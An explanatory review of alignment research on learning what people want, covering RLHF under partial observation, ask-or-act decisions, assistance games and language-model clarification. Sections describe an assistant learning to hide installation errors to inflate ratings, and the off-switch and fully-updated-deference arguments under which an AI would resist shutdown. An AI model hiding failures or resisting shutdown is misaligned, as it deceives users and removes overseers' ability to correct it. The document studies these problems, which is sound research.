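In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much a forced choice can hide by asking 24 language models which of two values mattered more and allowing them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Rankings that excluded neutral answers better predicted the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7.

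When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few firm choices remained. The experiment shows that a questionnaire with only two options can make indecision look like a preference, which a system would then treat as evidence about intent. It doesn't show how often people are undecided.

Constructed cases could also help people make up their minds. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares aligning AI with interpreting law, suggests having language models generate varied cases for people to discuss, with the discussion influencing which cases come next. Once people settled on a view about one case, the model would present others that resemble it in different ways, to find out how far the view extends. The resulting answers would be more useful than snap judgments. However, the choice and order of cases could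 influence what people conclude, so a developer would want to know whether another group shown different cases reached the same view.

### When people can't see what happened

People can also have a firm view of what they want but be mistaken about what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when evaluators see only part of what a system did, such as a log of its work.

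In the first example, an assistant installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 points to the user, not trying is worth 0, a failure with an error message is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −10 because the user finds out later. Installing with errors visible is then worth 2.5 points on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.

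But the evaluator sees only the log. When it shows neither success nor failure, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, and so rates the log −1. Hiding errors therefore earns an average rating of (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5, and RLHF will teach the assistant to do it. Installing normally would get the higher rating only if the evaluator thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50%.

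Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system gets a higher rating by making people overestimate its work more.

Their second example leads to the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value to stop people from underestimating it. A successful installation leaves the log silent unless the assistant chooses a verbose mode that fills the screen. Suppose a quiet success is worth 10 points and a verbose one 8, and that installation again succeeds half the time and loses 5 points when it visibly fails. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success, they value a silent log at 1. Installing quietly then gets an average rating of (1 − 5)/2 = −2 and installing verbosely gets (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5, so the assistant learns to be verbose. Greater trust in silent logs doesn't fix this, because doing nothing also leaves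 a silent log, with no risk of an error message. Once the evaluator values a silent log at more than 1.5, the assistant learns to skip the installation.

At least one of these problems has to occur whenever limited observation leads RLHF to a worse policy, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The proof is short. For any policy,

$$\text{average rating} - \text{average true value} = \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}$$

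where *Ē*⁺ is the average amount by which people overestimate the outcome and *Ē*⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Compared with the truly best policy, the one RLHF prefers has a higher rating and a lower true value, so the left side is larger. Either *Ē*⁺ has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or *Ē*⁻ has fallen, which is overjustification.

One remedy is to interpret each rating in light of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the system knows that a silent log made someone think the software was installed, it can count their approval as favouring installation, not silence. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback then determines the value of every course of action, up to a constant, except for differences that never affect any rating. No such differences remain in the verbose-mode example, but they do in the hidden-error example, where a successful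 installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off. Ratings reveal only the average value of those two outcomes, so a reward that strongly favours switching error messages off is still consistent with the feedback.

In four small simulations where the researchers specified the beliefs, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. Training that took beliefs into account found it in three, but in the fourth the assistant still hid errors. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was consistent with more than one answer.

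Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs about every event in a real task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling beliefs about a limited number of features instead:

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i f_i R_i, \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_i b_i R_i$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the degree to which feature *i* was present, *b*ᵢ is the degree to which the evaluator believed it was, and *R*ᵢ is how much they value it. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand earned approval for holding a ball when it was only hovering between the ball and the camera. Ordinary training rewards this hovering. A system that knew what the evaluators believed would conclude that they value grasping, and that their approval gives no information about whether they value hovering.

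To learn the value of hovering, the system would need a case in which people recognise it, such as a video from the side. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across everything they see, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Constructed cases could help provide that coverage, because whoever builds a case knows what happened in it and can show the evaluator the hidden part.

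The belief model's concepts can differ from the evaluator's, as long as a simple linear translation connects the two and preserves what the evaluator believes about each observation. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of a large pretrained model might be rich enough for this, but they leave testing to future work. A developer who tried it would still need some cases where the truth is known, to check that the model predicts evaluators' mistakes as well as their correct judgments.

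## What should a system do while intent is still unclear?

Nobody can answer every question in time, so a system often has to act while unsure what people want. The coding assistant from earlier gains 10 points by deleting some old logs if the person doesn't mind and loses 100 if they do. Suppose it could also compress the logs, which frees less space but is worth 2 points either way. Or it could ask, losing 1 point for the interruption, and then delete or compress the logs depending on the answer. For now, assume the answer is always right.

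If *p* is the probability that the person doesn't mind, the average scores are:

| Choice | Average score | *p* = 50% | *p* = 95% | *p* = 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 110*p* − 100 | −45 | 4.5 | 9.45 |
| Compress | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask first | 8*p* + 1 | 5 | 8.6 | 8.96 |

Deleting beats compressing once *p* passes about 93%, so an assistant that couldn't ask should delete above that point. But asking beats deleting until *p* reaches about 99%. Asking saves 102 points if the person minds, so it is worth the 1-point penalty unless the chance that they mind is below 1 in 102. Asking also beats compressing whenever *p* is above 12.5%.

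These thresholds depend on the assumptions. If the person answers correctly only 90% of the time, asking is the best choice only between about 64% and 98%. Asking is also less useful when people can undo mistakes. Suppose the person could restore the logs from a backup for a 3-point penalty, and the assistant would then compress them. A wrong deletion would score −1 instead of −100, and deleting without asking would be best above 67%.

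### Average, worst case and regret

Picking the highest average is only one possible rule. A system could instead pick the option with the best worst score, or the one with the smallest possible regret:

| Choice | Score if they don't mind | Score if they do | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −100 | −100 | 102 |
| Compress | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Ask first | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

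Under the worst-case rule, the assistant compresses the logs without asking, because a "no" would leave it with 1 point instead of 2. Minimizing the largest regret favours asking. Neither rule uses *p*, so each makes the same choice at 50% as at 99.99%. Ignoring *p* is an advantage unless somebody has a trustworthy estimate of it, in which case it wastes information.

The average has a less obvious flaw, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then for any plan ξ

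$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[w^\top \phi(\xi)\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[w]\right)^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Maximizing reward averaged over the possible weights is therefore the same as planning with the average weights. A robot that assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 behaves exactly like one that is certain lava is worth 0, so estimating its uncertainty has no effect on what it does.

This holds only if the robot can't learn anything more before it acts. An assistant that is 95% sure and can't ask should value deleting the logs the same as a guaranteed 4.5 points. If it can ask, asking before it deletes the logs raises its average score by 4.1, whereas it would have no reason to ask if the 4.5 points were guaranteed.

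### Worst compared with what?

Worst-case planning has a different problem, which is that its choice can change when the person's preferences haven't. Suppose we add 110 points to every outcome in the case where the person does mind. They would still prefer compressing to deleting by 102 points. But deleting now scores 10 whether or not they mind, while compressing scores 2 if they don't mind and 112 if they do, and asking scores 9 or 111. The worst-case rule now deletes the logs without asking, because deleting has the highest minimum score.

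Comparisons don't reveal such constants, so a worst-case planner needs a reference point, some outcome that it scores the same under every hypothesis. (Regret has one built in, because it measures each choice against the best available under the same hypothesis.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

| Reference point | What the robot tends to do when very uncertain |
|---|---|
| Its starting position | Stay where it is |
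| The average features of its behaviour in training | Repeat familiar behaviour |
| The other paths it could take | Choose a path that compares well with the others under every candidate reward |

The training features worked best in Lavaland. The researchers suspect this was because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps that a familiar kind of path usually existed. They expect the best choice to vary between tasks.

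They also had to decide whether to find the worst reward once for a whole path or separately for each step. Doing it for each step is more pessimistic, since there may be no single reward that is that bad at every step. It was also much more reliable, because the robot had only a limited sample of possible rewards, and a single sampled reward seldom captured the worst case for every terrain.

This caution means giving up some reward. At 99.9% confidence, deleting the logs earns 9.89 points on average, but a system following the original worst-case rule still compresses them for 2. The system can recover most of the lost reward by asking. For example, the robot that avoids a pot of gold only needs someone to tell it that gold is fine.

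### Assistance games and the off switch

An *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, builds asking and answering into the problem. The person and the system are two players with the same reward, but only the person knows the parameters θ that determine it. A pair of policies earns

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

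where *a*ᴴ is the person's action and *a*ᴿ the system's. The score depends on θ and not on the person's ratings, so the system gains nothing by hiding an error message from them. It does gain by asking questions, watching what they do and accepting corrections, whenever these reveal something useful about θ.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a very small game of this kind. A robot can take an action worth *U* to the person, switch itself off for 0 points, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The person knows *U* and the robot doesn't. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth

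$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

so it is never worse than acting or switching off. With the logs at 95% confidence, acting is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 9.5. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch working even though it is fairly sure of itself, because it expects the person to press the switch only when the action would do harm. In effect, the switch is a free question.

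People also make mistakes, so waiting for their approval isn't always worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. The more confident the robot is, the better the person's judgment has to be to justify waiting. In the logs example, a robot that is 95% confident should wait if the person is right more than 66% of the time, but at 99.9% confidence the person would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

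If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π(*U*) is the chance that the person allows an action worth *U*, and its slope π′ measures how strongly their decision responds to *U*. *C* is the event that they overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because interruptions aren't random, which shrinks to zero as the robot's uncertainty does. The second term is what the robot would lose if interruptions were random.

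Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the reason to defer runs out

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The Arbital entry *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

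In its example, an AI thinks three rewards are equally likely and starts to pursue one of them. Its programmers move to switch it off, so it concludes that one of the other two must be right. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 40, while people left to themselves would score 60 because they act on the right one. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But the AI might score 90 if it avoided shutdown, studied people until it knew which reward was right, and then pursued that reward. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

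Making the AI believe it can't learn any more doesn't help. It expects people to do well after a shutdown only if it thinks their behaviour reflects the right reward, in which case it could learn by watching them. If it thinks nothing could ever reveal the right reward, it plans using the average of the possible rewards and ignores its uncertainty.

Defenders of assistance games reply that this AI resists shutdown only when shutdown really would be worse for people. That follows if the AI initially gave the true reward some probability and has learned correctly since. They can also argue that a real system may stay uncertain about people's preferences for a very long time.

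The first reply seems right, but an off switch matters most when developers have got the AI's starting beliefs wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour that is. Asking people could improve its choice of colour but would never lead it to reconsider making paperclips. Arbital accepts that the problem would disappear if developers could specify starting beliefs that reliably lead to the right reward, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

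*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which programmers' errors in the candidate rewards remove a system's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If an assistant's hypotheses leave out the possibility that someone wants to keep old logs, it gains nothing by asking, and it will treat "don't delete them" as a mistake. Carey argues that safe shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works, rather than on the whole prior being right.

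*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. This advantage shrinks or disappears if the robot has the wrong model of what people care about or how often they make mistakes. The paper suggests that robots should look for signs that their model is wrong, and err on the side of obedience.

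Even a correct model may not be enough when the system knows things that people don't. Suppose the assistant knows that the logs are duplicates and the person doesn't. It might expect the person to refuse because they don't know this, and so not give them the choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a system playing optimally sometimes avoids shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the system defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game system will respect shutdown under demanding conditions, including that the system knows everything the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

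*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that not knowing which reward function a person has is different from not knowing whether they have one. If some values can't be compared on a single scale, there is no true reward function for the system to learn.

### How much would a system have to know?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on how much a proxy reward must convey about the intended reward before a very capable system can safely maximize it:

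$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\max}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, v\big)$$

The left side is the information in bits. *V*† is the lowest average score that counts as safe, where the best possible score is 1. *v* is roughly the score people could expect if the system maximized a reward unrelated to their wishes. *d*_KL measures how far apart *V*† and *v* are when treated as probabilities, and it grows as *v* approaches zero. *p*_max is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the system might face, that it could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for.

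The factor 1/*p*_max is there because any one good outcome may be impossible in the environment the system ends up in, so the proxy has to rank enough good outcomes that at least one is achievable.

With *V*† = 0.5, *v* = 0.001 and *p*_max at one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so if comparisons were the only source of information, people would have to make at least 4 million of them. Marklund and colleagues think the real number is far larger. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

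The formula is proved, but those numbers are guesses, since nobody has measured *v* or *p*_max for a real system. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is clearly false of human preferences. A second version of the theorem lets similar outcomes share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely lowers the bound if similar outcomes are also achievable in the same environments.

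The bound applies to a reward that developers fix before the system learns about its environment. It doesn't cover a system that keeps asking what people want, which Marklund and colleagues name as a possible remedy and leave to future work. They also prove that, under a mild condition, a system with even a tiny amount of information can do better than one with none if it optimizes weakly enough. So the bound is a reason to limit how strongly a system pursues a fixed reward, or not to fix the reward at all. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, uses King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, to argue for not fixing it. The story could have ended well if the genie had asked whether he meant food too.

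### Assistance games with more than a few goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only when there were about twenty possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, an assistant tries to help a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, but can't see the person's plan.

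Standard reinforcement learning failed because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses those predictions to plan. With this assistant, a simulated builder needed 179 actions per house instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper reduced the number only to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that after a player corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others itself.

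The training required a realistic simulated person. Simulated players trained only to maximize reward built much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions badly. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of real players. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses. The experiment therefore shows that a system can handle a huge number of goals, but not what happens when the person's goal is of a kind the system never considered.

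Theoretical work has also made progress on the computing problem. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which one action by the person can reveal the goal. When several actions are equally good for the task, a person who knows the robot is watching can pick the one that best signals what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who both learn over many rounds. Their average shortfall per round, measured against a benchmark of about 63% of the best achievable score, shrinks towards zero.

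### Do language models ask?

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the ask-or-act calculation to language models. Their method, REVOIR, works like this:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It proposes questions, and simulates how a user with each of those intentions would answer.
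3. It estimates how much better its action would be after hearing the answer.
4. It asks only if that improvement is worth more than the effort of reading and answering the question.

In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of them when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked.

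When users could correct wrong answers to ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on corrections instead, so the total number of questions and corrections fell. With every other method, that total rose. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions, not more, when given more reasoning effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models spent the extra reasoning on improving their answer without checking whether they had understood the question.

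*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find out what a vague request means. A simulated user who wanted a toy excavator might start with "I need something to keep him busy". The model could talk to the user for up to 15 turns and had to rank 15 candidate tasks. On average, 14 models put the right task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding, compared with about 7% for guessing. The GPT-5.4 models usually committed to a task within about two turns. A small Qwen model talked for longer, taking six to nine turns, but was still right only 16% of the time in shopping. The researchers ran the models with reasoning off or as low as possible, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

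In a separate test with five products and more specific requests, people identified the right product 48% of the time. The best model scored 37%, but with only 50 human sessions, that gap could be chance. The typical model scored about 25%, which is a more convincing gap. When models read the conversations people had conducted, their typical score rose to 49.5%. So the models could work out what the user wanted once somebody had asked the right questions, but they were weak at asking those questions themselves.

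Training helps somewhat. Reinforcement learning raised the small Qwen model's success rate in shopping from 15% to 24%, and cut the share of conversations in which it was confidently wrong from 53% to 19%. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about underspecified programming tasks by rewarding relevant questions that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

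These studies count questions, turns or words, which is only a rough measure of how much asking burdens the user. Nearly all the users were simulated, and a simulated user doesn't get annoyed or stop reading. The penalty assumed for each question strongly affects when a system should ask. If the penalty for each question about the logs were 5 points instead of 1, asking would be best only between about 63% and 95% confidence. An assistant will pester people if it underestimates the penalty, or delete files it should have asked about if it overestimates it.
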